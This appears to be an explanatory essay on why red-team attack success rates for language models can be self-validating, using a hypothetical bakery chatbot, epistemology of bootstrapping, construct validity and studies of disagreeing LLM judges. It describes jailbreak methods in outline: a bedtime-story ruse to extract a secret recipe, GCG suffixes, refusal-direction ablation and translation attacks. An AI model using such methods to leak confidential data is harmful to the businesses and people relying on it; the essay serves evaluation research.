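# Self-validation in AI safety testing: when the test that defines success is also its only proof

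## The parts of a red-team evaluation and where it can become circular

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, in order to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. AI developers use it to learn whether a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) will produce material it should withhold, such as working malware or a private person's address. Many of these exercises measure the share of attacks that succeed, and developers and researchers cite that figure as evidence that one system is safer than another. A person or program must decide which attacks succeeded. When the procedure that defines success is also the only evidence that success occurred, the test cannot reveal its own mistakes, and its result is self-validating.

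### From examples of failure to rates

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government with a red team in the Soviet role. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. These exercises mostly aimed to find weaknesses and question assumptions. A 2023 US executive order similarly defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition and calls it strikingly vague. Its review of six industry and public exercises and of the research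 literature found no consensus on what such an exercise should cover or how to assess it.

An example of failure needs little theory to support it. If a tester gets a model to write malware, a specialist can examine the code, and the finding is valid regardless of how the tester obtained it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of existence proof and largely exempt it from their criticism. A failure rate is harder to establish because it depends on every verdict used to calculate it, including those that nobody reread.

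The move towards rates was well under way by 2022. That year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 paid testers for the AI company Anthropic to measure harmful output as well as discover it. They compared attack success across three sizes and four types of model. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated both the attacks and the judging. One language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive. Finding that many failures by hand would have been expensive. Two years later, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences in one standard comparison.

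*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it releases a new model and compares the results with earlier versions or with set thresholds. Such comparisons require more of the testing than a search for examples does. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, contrasts testers who have only a broad instruction and their own ingenuity with testers who follow a written specification of attack categories, difficulty and scoring. The first group may find failures that nobody expected, but their success rate is hard to interpret because the difficulty and coverage of their attacks remain unknown until afterwards.

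### One request, followed from goal to claim

Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant for its customers. Its instructions contain the recipe for the bakery's rye loaf, some supplier prices and other information that the assistant should not reveal. The bakery hires an evaluator to find out how easily a stranger can extract this information. The target system is the assistant together with its instructions and any filters around it.

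The evaluator first needs a threat model, which states the attackers, goals, resources and access the test is meant to represent. The attacker might be a curious customer with ten minutes to spare, or a competitor who employs a programmer and can send thousands of messages. Without a threat model, a low attack success rate could mean that the assistant is robust or only that the attacks were weak.

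One goal on the evaluator's list is to get the rye recipe. A direct request fails, so the evaluator asks for a bedtime story in which an old baker teaches his granddaughter to make the loaf, with all the quantities. The assistant writes the story, which includes 500 grams of rye flour, a spoonful of salt and a night's rest for the dough.

A judge now has to decide whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, a classifier, a simple search for phrases of refusal, or a second language model with written instructions. The bakery's evaluator uses a language model and asks it whether the reply contains a recipe for rye bread. It returns a 1, for yes. The evaluator does the same for 50 goals, with one attack on each, and the judge returns fifteen 1s. The attack success rate, or ASR, is 30 per cent:

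$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th goal, $R_i$ is the target system's response, $J$ is the judge's verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $N$ is the number of goals. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate the same way, except that their judge is a classifier and $N$ is the number of test cases. Studies differ in what they count, and the differences can be large.

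The developer then rewrites the assistant's instructions, and the evaluator repeats the test. This time the judge returns five 1s, which gives an ASR of 10 per cent, and the developer announces that the new assistant leaks a third as often as the old one.

But nobody has compared the recipe in the story with the bakery's own. Suppose the judge caught every real leak, but twelve of the fifteen "leaks" it counted in the first round were invented recipes for ordinary rye bread, like those in any cookbook, and only three were real. In the second round it counted five, of which one was invented and four were real. The ASR fell from 30 to 10 per cent, while true disclosures rose from three to four. The evaluator's arithmetic is correct, but the developer's claim is false. Running the judge again on all one hundred replies would only produce the same verdicts.

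Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought personal information. On manual review, some of the addresses in the replies seemed to be neither real nor accurate, and other details, such as social security numbers, were difficult to check. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for fake news and answers with a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, plus a note that the story is false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, though a human reader might see no plausible harm in the reply.

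Even when the verdicts are correct, a measured harm rate may not hold outside the conditions of the test. Kaur points out that the rate depends on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model, so it can change even when the model does not. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that a low ASR under one judge or set of prompts does not show that a model is broadly robust, and that a high ASR under adaptive attacks may not reflect the risk from ordinary users.

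### The success criterion and the judge

The bakery's test went wrong because two things had the same name. The first is the success criterion, $s$, which is the standard for a successful attack that the evaluator means to apply. Here, it is whether a reply discloses the bakery's confidential information. The second is the judge, $J$, which is the program the evaluator ran. It looked for a rye bread recipe. Both take a response and a goal and return 1 or 0, but they return different values for the bedtime story.

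Chouldechova and colleagues place this distinction in a three-step framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure abstract concepts such as democracy. First, the evaluator takes a loose concept, for instance that the assistant should be discreet, and makes it precise by specifying which disclosures count, which goals matter, and under what conditions the attacker works. The success criterion $s$ belongs to this step, and Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as one component of the threat model. Next, the evaluator turns the precise version into a procedure, with a list of prompts, an attack method and a judge. Finally, the evaluator runs the procedure and obtains an ASR.

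An evaluator can define the concept badly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error and the result would still have nothing to do with safety. In the bakery's case, a criterion that covered recipes and prices but not the staff's telephone numbers would be a milder fault of the same kind. A different fault arises between $s$ and $J$ when the definition is sound but the judge does not follow it.

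The criterion $s$ is an ideal, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an oracle because an evaluator usually cannot consult it while the test is running. For a company's content policy, it might be the ruling of an expert who had read the response and the policy carefully. People still use the test to draw conclusions about $s$, not about how often a language model detects violations. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many studies never state a criterion and go straight from a word like "safety" to a set of prompts and a judge. Without a stated criterion, a figure for the judge's accuracy has no clear meaning.

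### What self-validation is

A test result is self-validating when its only support comes from the procedure that also defines what the result means. The bakery's first report was self-validating because the judge's verdicts determined in practice what counted as a leak and were also the only evidence that any leak had happened. If an employee had compared the fifteen replies with the real recipe, that would have supplied an outside label, a verdict reached without the judge under examination, and the result would no longer have rested on the judge alone.

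Circularity concerns the evidence for a result, so the judge in a circular evaluation can still be accurate. Measurement error is a separate problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of language-model judges against 6,442 samples with human-verified labels, where the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. The auditors could detect this error because they had labels that did not come from the judges. Users of a flawless judge that nobody had ever checked would be worse informed than those auditors, because they would have no grounds for trusting it.

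Contamination of training data is a separate fault. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an evaluator who runs the same benchmark, a standard set of test items, on two versions of a system, unaware that the developers had included the benchmark in the second version's training data. The comparison is invalid even if the judge scored every response correctly. New test items would reveal the contamination, but they do not help with a self-validating result if the same unchecked judge scores them.

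Self-validation does not require dishonesty either. Ganguli and colleagues asked their testers which of two replies was more harmful and used the answers to train a preference model, which predicts such choices. They used this model to train chat models towards replies that it scored as harmless, and then to score how well those chat models withstood attack. By that score, larger chat models were harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues report all of this, and point out in a footnote that the training had aimed at the same score. Taken alone, the trend is self-validating, although they do not describe it that way.

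The paper also reports the testers' ratings of their own success, which did not come from the preference model. These ratings show no clear trend with model size, so they don't support the trend in the preference model's scores. They do give some support to another finding, that the hardest systems to attack were those that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the ones the preference model scored as least harmful. The ratings are a weak check, because reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations reached only poor to fair agreement on which attacks had succeeded. The lack of a trend in them does not prove that the preference model's scores were wrong.

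The problem has no settled name. Neuroscientists speak of circular analysis when researchers use the same data to select a result and to test it. In medicine, incorporation bias arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, the procedure that doctors treat as correct when they assess a new test. Machine-learning researchers speak of judge hacking when a judge scores output highly even though it doesn't meet the criterion, and of preference leakage when a judge has a bias towards a model related to it, such as one trained partly on the judge's output. These special cases overlap, and none covers the whole problem. *ARES* (2026), which presents a system for finding and repairing flaws in language models, refers to a "potential circular dependency" between the two tasks.

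### Where circularity can enter

Circularity can enter through the choice of attacks as well as through the judge's definition of success. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had scored their attack methods on the same metric that the methods had optimised. In *CART* (2026), a current automated red-teaming system, the judge answers a single prompt with both a verdict on the response and a recommended next attack, so its definition of failure also guides the search for failures. The table lists five places where circularity can enter, using the bakery as an example.

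| Part of the evaluation | How circularity enters | In the bakery's test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The evaluator never states $s$, so success means whatever $J$ flags | A leak is any reply that the judge labels a leak |
| Judge | The only check on $J$ is $J$ itself, or a model that learned from its verdicts | The evaluator runs the judge twice and reports that the verdicts agree |
| Attacks | $J$ selects or trains the attacks that it later scores, or the developer tunes the system on the attacks that will test it | The evaluator rewrites the bedtime story until the judge returns a 1 |
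| Tested model | Training has rewarded the model for $J$'s approval, or the model behaves differently under test | The developer trains the assistant on the judge's verdicts |
| Organisation | One body sets $s$, picks $J$, runs the test and chooses what to publish | The developer tests its own assistant and releases only the 10 per cent |

Fixing one of these points leaves the others unchanged. If the bakery hires an outside firm but gives it the developer's judge prompt, the firm will still count invented recipes as leaks, even if it is commercially independent. *ARES* keeps its judge out of the repair stage so that the final model does not learn to score well with that judge, but the judge still classifies the failures found in the search stage.

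## Why a test cannot confirm its own definition of success

Rerunning the bakery's judge on the same replies would provide no further evidence that its verdicts are correct. Philosophers who study knowledge have examined the same mistake in a simpler example, in which a driver tests her fuel gauge by looking only at the gauge.

### The fuel gauge

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010) retells an example that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the reading matched the contents of the tank. She repeats this on many other days, with other readings, and records a match every time. She then concludes that the gauge is reliable.

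The gauge works, but Roxanne has learned nothing about whether it does. A broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record, because her only evidence about the tank was the reading she was supposed to be checking.

Vogel used the story to criticise reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She can deduce from these two beliefs that the gauge is right this time, and generalise from many such cases that it is reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she can justify her trust in the gauge just by reading it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

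In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think it reliable. Such theories make knowledge too easy to get. Under a stricter principle, which *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes from Cohen, a source gives a person knowledge only if she knows that it is reliable. This would block Roxanne's reasoning, but it is then hard to explain how anyone could learn that her own eyesight is reliable, since she would have to use her senses to find out.

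Titelbaum objects to what Roxanne could have predicted. Before she starts, she knows that she will record a match every day, wherever the needle points. He calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it exactly. Let $p$ be the claim that the gauge is reliable. Let $J$ mean that Roxanne has justification for a claim, and $K$ that she knows it, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the times before and after her investigation. The investigation is no-lose if all of these hold:

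$$\neg J_1\,p \qquad K_1[\neg J_2\,\neg p] \qquad K_1[p \rightarrow J_2\,p]$$

A person begins without justification for $p$. She knows that she will not end up with justification for rejecting $p$, and that she will end up with justification for $p$ if it is true. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification allows this combination, apart from a few exceptions such as memory loss.

He gives the example of a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is false. The jester is a ladies' man and all his stories are true. But the king would have heard much the same stories either way, so he has no better reason to believe the rumour than before.

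Vogel had doubted that a process is defective just because it can return only one answer. The process by which a person knows she is conscious works this way, and it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that a conscious person already has justification for believing she is conscious, so she has nothing to gain by investigating. Roxanne, however, starts with no justification for her conclusion and supposedly acquires it by investigating.

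### What the philosophers disagree about

They disagree mainly about which step in Roxanne's reasoning fails, and about what a theory must give up to block her conclusion. Vogel thinks the last step fails, where she generalises from her record. He proposes that nobody can use a rule of reasoning to justify believing that the rule is reliable.

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, argues that Vogel's rule applies too late in the reasoning. In his example, a person tests her colour vision on coloured cards, reasoning that a card looks red, so it is red, so her vision worked. Suppose an oracle has told her that if her vision works a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable. She can now deduce that it is reliable from her record without generalising, but the procedure is just as absurd. Vogel's rule must either forbid a valid deduction from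 justified premises or, if it covers only generalisations, allow the absurd conclusion. Titelbaum makes a similar point about a gauge that Roxanne knows to be either always right or always wrong. She could then "prove" that it is always right after a single glance.

Cohen's own answer is that no step is faulty. Anyone entitled to infer that a card is red because it looks red is already entitled, before she looks at any card, to believe that if it looks red, it is red. When she looks, she learns the card's colour but nothing about how reliable her eyes are. This answer replaces his 2002 position, which he now considers unsuccessful. He accepts its odd consequence that people have some justification for trusting their senses before they have any experience of how well their senses work.

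Titelbaum holds that a theory that avoids both scepticism and no-lose investigations must drop one of two attractive ideas. One is that whatever follows logically from justified beliefs is itself justified. The other is externalism, the idea that justification can depend on facts the believer cannot detect. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism. If he is right, a theory that allows bootstrapping is worth considering.

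An evaluator can leave much of this dispute unresolved. It is hard partly because people cannot step outside their senses to check them all at once, so some circular support may be unavoidable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was mostly optimistic that people can justify trusting a source despite such circularity. A fuel gauge is easier to check because a driver can put a dipstick in the tank, and the bakery can compare the assistant's replies with its own written recipe. Cohen's diagnosis still applies to the judge, because any reason the evaluator has to believe its verdicts is one she had before the test began.

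### The same point in probabilities

The argument doesn't depend on a theory of justification. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor, 2026) argues that Bayesian tools can solve some of the most pressing problems for reliabilism. The basic Bayesian calculation also makes the trouble with self-checking easy to see. A Bayesian assigns a probability to a claim, then revises it by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

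Suppose the bakery's judge recognises a recipe only when it contains weights. Many bakers write recipes as proportions of the flour, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant has a flaw, $F$, which lets customers get the recipe in that form. The judge cannot see this leak. A pass, meaning a run in which the judge flags nothing, is therefore equally likely with or without the flaw. By Bayes' rule,

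$$P(F \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(\text{pass} \mid F)\,P(F) + P(\text{pass} \mid \neg F)\,P(\neg F)}$$

When $P(\text{pass} \mid F)$ and $P(\text{pass} \mid \neg F)$ are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability of $F$ after a pass is still $P(F)$. If it was 20 per cent before the first run, it is still 20 per cent after 1,000 passes.

Now let the evaluator ask a baker to examine the assistant once. Suppose the baker catches 60 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A pass now has a probability of 0.4 if the flaw is present and 1 if it is absent:

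$$P(F \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.08}{0.88} \approx 0.091$$

Of every 100 such assistants, 20 would have the flaw. The baker would catch 12 of them but pass the other 8, as well as the 80 sound ones, so the flawed share would fall from 20 per cent to 9.1 per cent (8 of 88). This one outside check, though imperfect, would lower the share more than 1,000 runs of the judge did.

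The evaluator could learn from the baker only because the baker might have found a flaw. Before the examination, there was a 12 per cent chance of a discovery, which would have raised the probability of the flaw to 100 per cent, and an 88 per cent chance of a pass, which would lower it to 9.1 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average 20 per cent, which was the probability before the examination. Because this balance holds for every test, a test that could not raise the probability of a flaw cannot lower it either. Titelbaum's objection to no-lose investigations is similar, though he defines them without probabilities.

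An evaluator might object that she doesn't know whether the judge can detect the flaw. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the judge would certainly detect the leak at least once in 1,000 runs and that it could never detect it. A clean record then has a probability of 0.5 if the flaw is present, and it lowers the probability of the flaw from 20 to 11.1 per cent. Further clean runs will not lower it any more, because the remaining 11.1 per cent is entirely the possibility of a flaw the judge cannot detect. The clean runs also cannot justify the even odds she started from, so she needs some other evidence of what the judge can detect.

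Repeating the outside check has a similar limit. A second pass by the baker lowers the probability from 9.1 to 3.8 per cent if his misses are random, but leaves it at 9.1 per cent if he always overlooks the same 40 per cent of flaws. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so adding a second helps only to the extent that it would catch what the first missed.

### Detectors and known signals

Someone has to decide whether an outside check works, too. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that in new areas of science this decision becomes circular, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, faint disturbances predicted by the general theory of relativity. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and they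 don't yet know whether the correct result is to find waves or not.

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built a gravitational-wave detector from a large aluminium bar, with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. In 1969 he claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's chapter, reports that Weber criticised all six and that some of his critics found fault with five of them. When Collins interviewed scientists about whom they believed, they mentioned the experimenters' reputations, universities and even nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter, and that the physicists settled it by negotiation.

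Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, disputed this in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) and again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*. His main reply concerns calibration, which means testing an instrument on a signal of known size. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and found the pulses, but Weber's apparatus, with his method of analysis, could not detect such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and found no waves even when they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method. Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement against Weber, although no formal rule dictated it.

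Collins had anticipated the appeal to calibration, and argued that it works only if the known signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown one. One researcher doubted this in Weber's case, because a pulse applied to one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar. He tried instead to calibrate his own detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Franklin answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravitational-wave case is unusual. In most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate, and where its adequacy is unclear, physicists work hard to establish it. The notes also quote Collins's admission that with a new type of laser the circle "was readily broken", because everyone agreed that a working laser should be able to vaporise concrete.

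Franklin has the stronger argument about whether evidence can break the circle. A physicist can know the energy of a test pulse without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, so calibration adds information that does not come from the disputed result. Collins is right that the question then becomes whether the pulse resembles the wave, but the rotating bar shows that physicists can investigate that too. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) offers common ground by describing the dispute as both social and evidential: the experiments alone may not have been enough to end it, but there were good reasons to find some experts more credible than others.

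Evaluators can calibrate a red-team test by planting a known fault in a system and seeing whether the test finds it. Collins's objection applies here too, because the planted fault may be easier to detect than the faults the test is meant to find. Even if the bakery's judge catches a recipe that the evaluator pasted into a reply as a plain list, it may miss the same recipe in a bedtime story.

### When a procedure can expose its own failure

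Scientists may still be able to use a procedure's own results to support it in some cases. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, oppose the blanket ban recommended by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that modest restrictions are enough to stop cases like Roxanne's. Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980), a well-known contribution to that discussion, allowed scientists to use parts of a theory to test it, provided that different data could have counted against the theory.

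Galileo's telescope meets this condition. A primitive telescope might well have produced false spots of light near Jupiter. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the spots he took for moons went into eclipse and moved like a small planetary system, a pattern a faulty lens would hardly have produced. If the spots had moved erratically, the telescope's own images would have given him reason to distrust it.

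A procedure loses this protection if its users look for errors only when they dislike the answer. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, a magnetic property, and stopped looking for systematic errors once they got a value of 1, which matched their theoretical model. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and eventually agreed on a different value.

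Running a judge twice on the same reply is a harmless way to reuse it when testing its consistency, because two different verdicts would expose a fault. Matching verdicts are some evidence that the judge is consistent, but not that it can recognise a leak, since a judge that always overlooks proportions would also return the same verdict twice.

### If success is whatever the test measures

The argument so far assumes that there is a fact about success apart from the test, but a developer could reject that assumption. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to measure it. On this view, known as operationalism, length is whatever one finds by laying rods end to end. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. If a leak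 is by definition a reply that the bakery's judge flags, the judge cannot be wrong about leaks, and its verdicts need no outside confirmation.

This defence has strengths. Bridgman wanted to stop physicists from assuming that a concept kept its meaning in conditions where nobody had measured it, and safety researchers who leave "harmful" undefined would benefit from the same discipline. If a developer reports that a named judge with a published prompt flagged 15 of 50 replies before a change and 5 of 50 afterwards, the claim is exact and others can repeat the measurement. The developer can also use the figures to study what affects the judge's verdicts, and neither the report nor the study needs an outside label.

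But under operationalism, an evaluator who changes the judge can no longer compare the new results with the old ones. Bridgman accepted that measuring with rods and measuring with light are different operations, and so strictly define different concepts of length. By the same rule, each new judge defines a new kind of leak. The defence also leaves no grounds for calling any judge bad, even the rule from the previous section that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains "hibiscus". Boring himself offered his definition as a narrow starting point, to be used until research allowed a broader one.

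The bakery hired an evaluator because it wants to keep its recipe from competitors, not to learn how often a program returns a 1. When the developer announces that the assistant "leaks a third as often", customers and managers rightly understand "leaks" in its ordinary sense. The operational claim was true by definition, but the announcement is a claim about the world, and the definition provides no evidence for it. The reasoning becomes circular when the developer widens a sound claim about the judge's verdicts to "leaks less" or "safe" and offers the same verdicts as proof.

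### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem because they could not observe intelligence or anxiety directly and were not content to define either as a test score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is the attribute a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test captures it. Their method is to set out how the construct should relate to other, observable things, derive predictions from those relations, and check whether the test scores match them.

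The bakery's assistant cannot leak a recipe that it doesn't have. If the evaluator removes the rye recipe from the assistant's instructions and repeats the attacks aimed at that recipe, a valid measure of leaks should therefore fall to almost zero. The judge in the original test would still flag invented rye recipes, so its score might hardly change. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a failed prediction has several possible explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have gone wrong, for example because the evaluator overlooked a second copy of the recipe. Even so, this experiment could produce evidence against the judge, which the original test could not do because the judge was its only evidence.

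They also explained how a measure can become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. People first valued the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. The readings then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into more physical laws, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Similarly, early intelligence tests gained credibility by agreeing with teachers' judgements, and psychologists later trusted the tests over the teachers. A language-model judge could in principle become more trusted than human raters in the same way, but only through a record of successful predictions confirmed by evidence other than its own verdicts.

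Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this reasoning into a table in 1959. They asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Two methods that measure the same trait should agree, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should stay distinct even when they use the same method, which they called discriminant validity.

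Suppose the evaluator tests 40 versions of the assistant for leaks and for chattiness, meaning how long and friendly its replies are. The judge scores each version on both, and so does an employee who has the bakery's records but hasn't seen the judge's verdicts. The numbers in the table are invented, and those in brackets show how closely each method's scores match when it scores the same replies twice.

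| | Judge: leaks | Judge: chattiness | Employee: leaks | Employee: chattiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: leaks | (0.95) | | | |
| Judge: chattiness | 0.80 | (0.93) | | |
| Employee: leaks | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.88) | |
| Employee: chattiness | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | (0.90) |

The judge's leak scores have a correlation of just 0.30 with the employee's, although both are supposed to measure leaks. A developer who reported only the 0.95 would hide this and make the judge look excellent. The judge's leak scores are more strongly correlated with chattiness scores, at 0.80 with its own and 0.60 with the employee's, so the judge seems to treat a long, friendly reply as a leak. The employee's leak and chattiness scores are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.20, so the overlap probably comes from the judge rather than from the assistants.

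The comparison is useful only if the two methods have different weaknesses. Biologists believe the dense bodies they see in cells are real partly because very different kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots. Ian Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false image. If the bakery replaced its employee with a second language model that also mistook friendliness for disclosure, agreement might rise from 0.30 to 0.90 without either model becoming better at finding leaks.

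## How attack success is defined, inherited and counted

Researchers can't check whether a judge measures attack success correctly until someone defines success. Most red-team studies use a loose criterion, usually harm, and many take their definition of it from another source.

### Borrowed definitions

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and recorded the source of each one's definition of harm. Only five papers introduced a new definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judging model, and 23 gave none. These groups overlap because some papers combined approaches. The pattern was similar for the types of harm tested: 53 papers reused an existing list, four proposed a new one, and 19 had none. The review covers papers from major academic venues up to June 2025, so industry reports may differ.

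Borrowing a scoring method saves work and can make results easier to compare, but it also brings in choices that nobody may have examined for years. Many studies score replies with a list of refusal phrases that goes back to a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, and they count a single match as a refusal. The version that Wan and colleagues reproduce has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "never". *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing how further training affects a model's safety, uses a similar list that also contains "Hello!" and "OpenAI".

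If the bakery's evaluator used the 37 phrases, a reply that began with "Hello!" and gave the real rye recipe would count as a refusal. So would a reply that gave the recipe and added that rye dough should never be kneaded for long.

### Eight evaluators on the same replies

Wan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They gave the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most, to two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using two attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. Refusal-direction ablation removes a pattern in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing. The experiment produced 2,080 replies.

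Eight evaluators scored every reply: a refusal-phrase search, three classifiers, and the language model GPT-4o under each of four sets of instructions. The first author, Ruyuan Wan, labelled the 1,040 replies to the GCG attack without seeing the evaluators' scores, using a criterion written after a pilot round and then left unchanged.

By Wan's labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent of requests to Llama-3. The eight evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and both extremes came from the same 520 Llama-3 replies. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that Wan had labelled as successes.

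With so few successes, the plain percentage of matching verdicts says little. A judge that never flagged anything would match Wan's labels on 992 of the 1,040 replies, or 95.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two sets of verdicts match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if each rater kept the same overall rates of yes and no but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

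OpenAI Moderation, a classifier for harmful text, had the lowest kappa. It flagged 58 replies, only 13 of which Wan had labelled as successes, and missed 35 others that Wan had labelled as successes. Its labels matched Wan's on 960 replies, so $p_o$ is 0.923. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.903, so kappa is 0.21. GPT-4o did best when its instructions listed criteria and asked for a yes or no. It matched Wan's labels on 98.4 per cent of replies, for a kappa of 0.81.

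An evaluator can get the right ASR while misjudging which replies were successes. GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5 without stated criteria, and a rating of 3 or more counted as success. It flagged 48 replies, the same number as Wan, but Wan had labelled 16 of them as failures. The same ratings gave an ASR of 4.6 per cent with that cutoff and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 counted, as in some papers.

Two evaluators also ranked the models in opposite order. The attack success rate was higher for Llama-2 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4 per cent, against 1.9 for Llama-3) but higher for Llama-3 under OpenAI Moderation (7.7 per cent, against 3.5 for Llama-2). Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Wan's labels showed no clear difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake-news and fake-review replies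 from Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation, which reads the reply without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

The experiment's main weakness is that all the human labels come from one person, Wan. A kappa of 0.81 means close agreement with Wan, and a second annotator might have ranked a different evaluator first. Any conclusion about which evaluator was right therefore depends on Wan's labels, although the finding that the evaluators disagreed does not. Wan also could not verify some replies, such as those with claims about the history of an unfamiliar country. The experiment used English requests from one dataset and two fairly old models, and nobody labelled the replies to the ablation attack.

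Ablation was far more effective than GCG under all eight evaluators, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Comparisons between other attacks may be less stable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One method, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, had the highest ASR of the eight (96.0 per cent) when a phrase search scored the replies, and the lowest (2.7 per cent) when a language model scored how specific and convincing they were. For one of the three models tested, 31 of 50 selected replies had only translated the request back into English.

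### Compliance and harm

Some of these disagreements come from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb. Others arise because one evaluator checks whether the model did what the attacker asked, while another checks whether its reply could cause harm.

A model can comply, at least loosely, with a request for fake news without writing something that would deceive many readers, as one did with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. In the experiment, Llama-3 answered another fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody.

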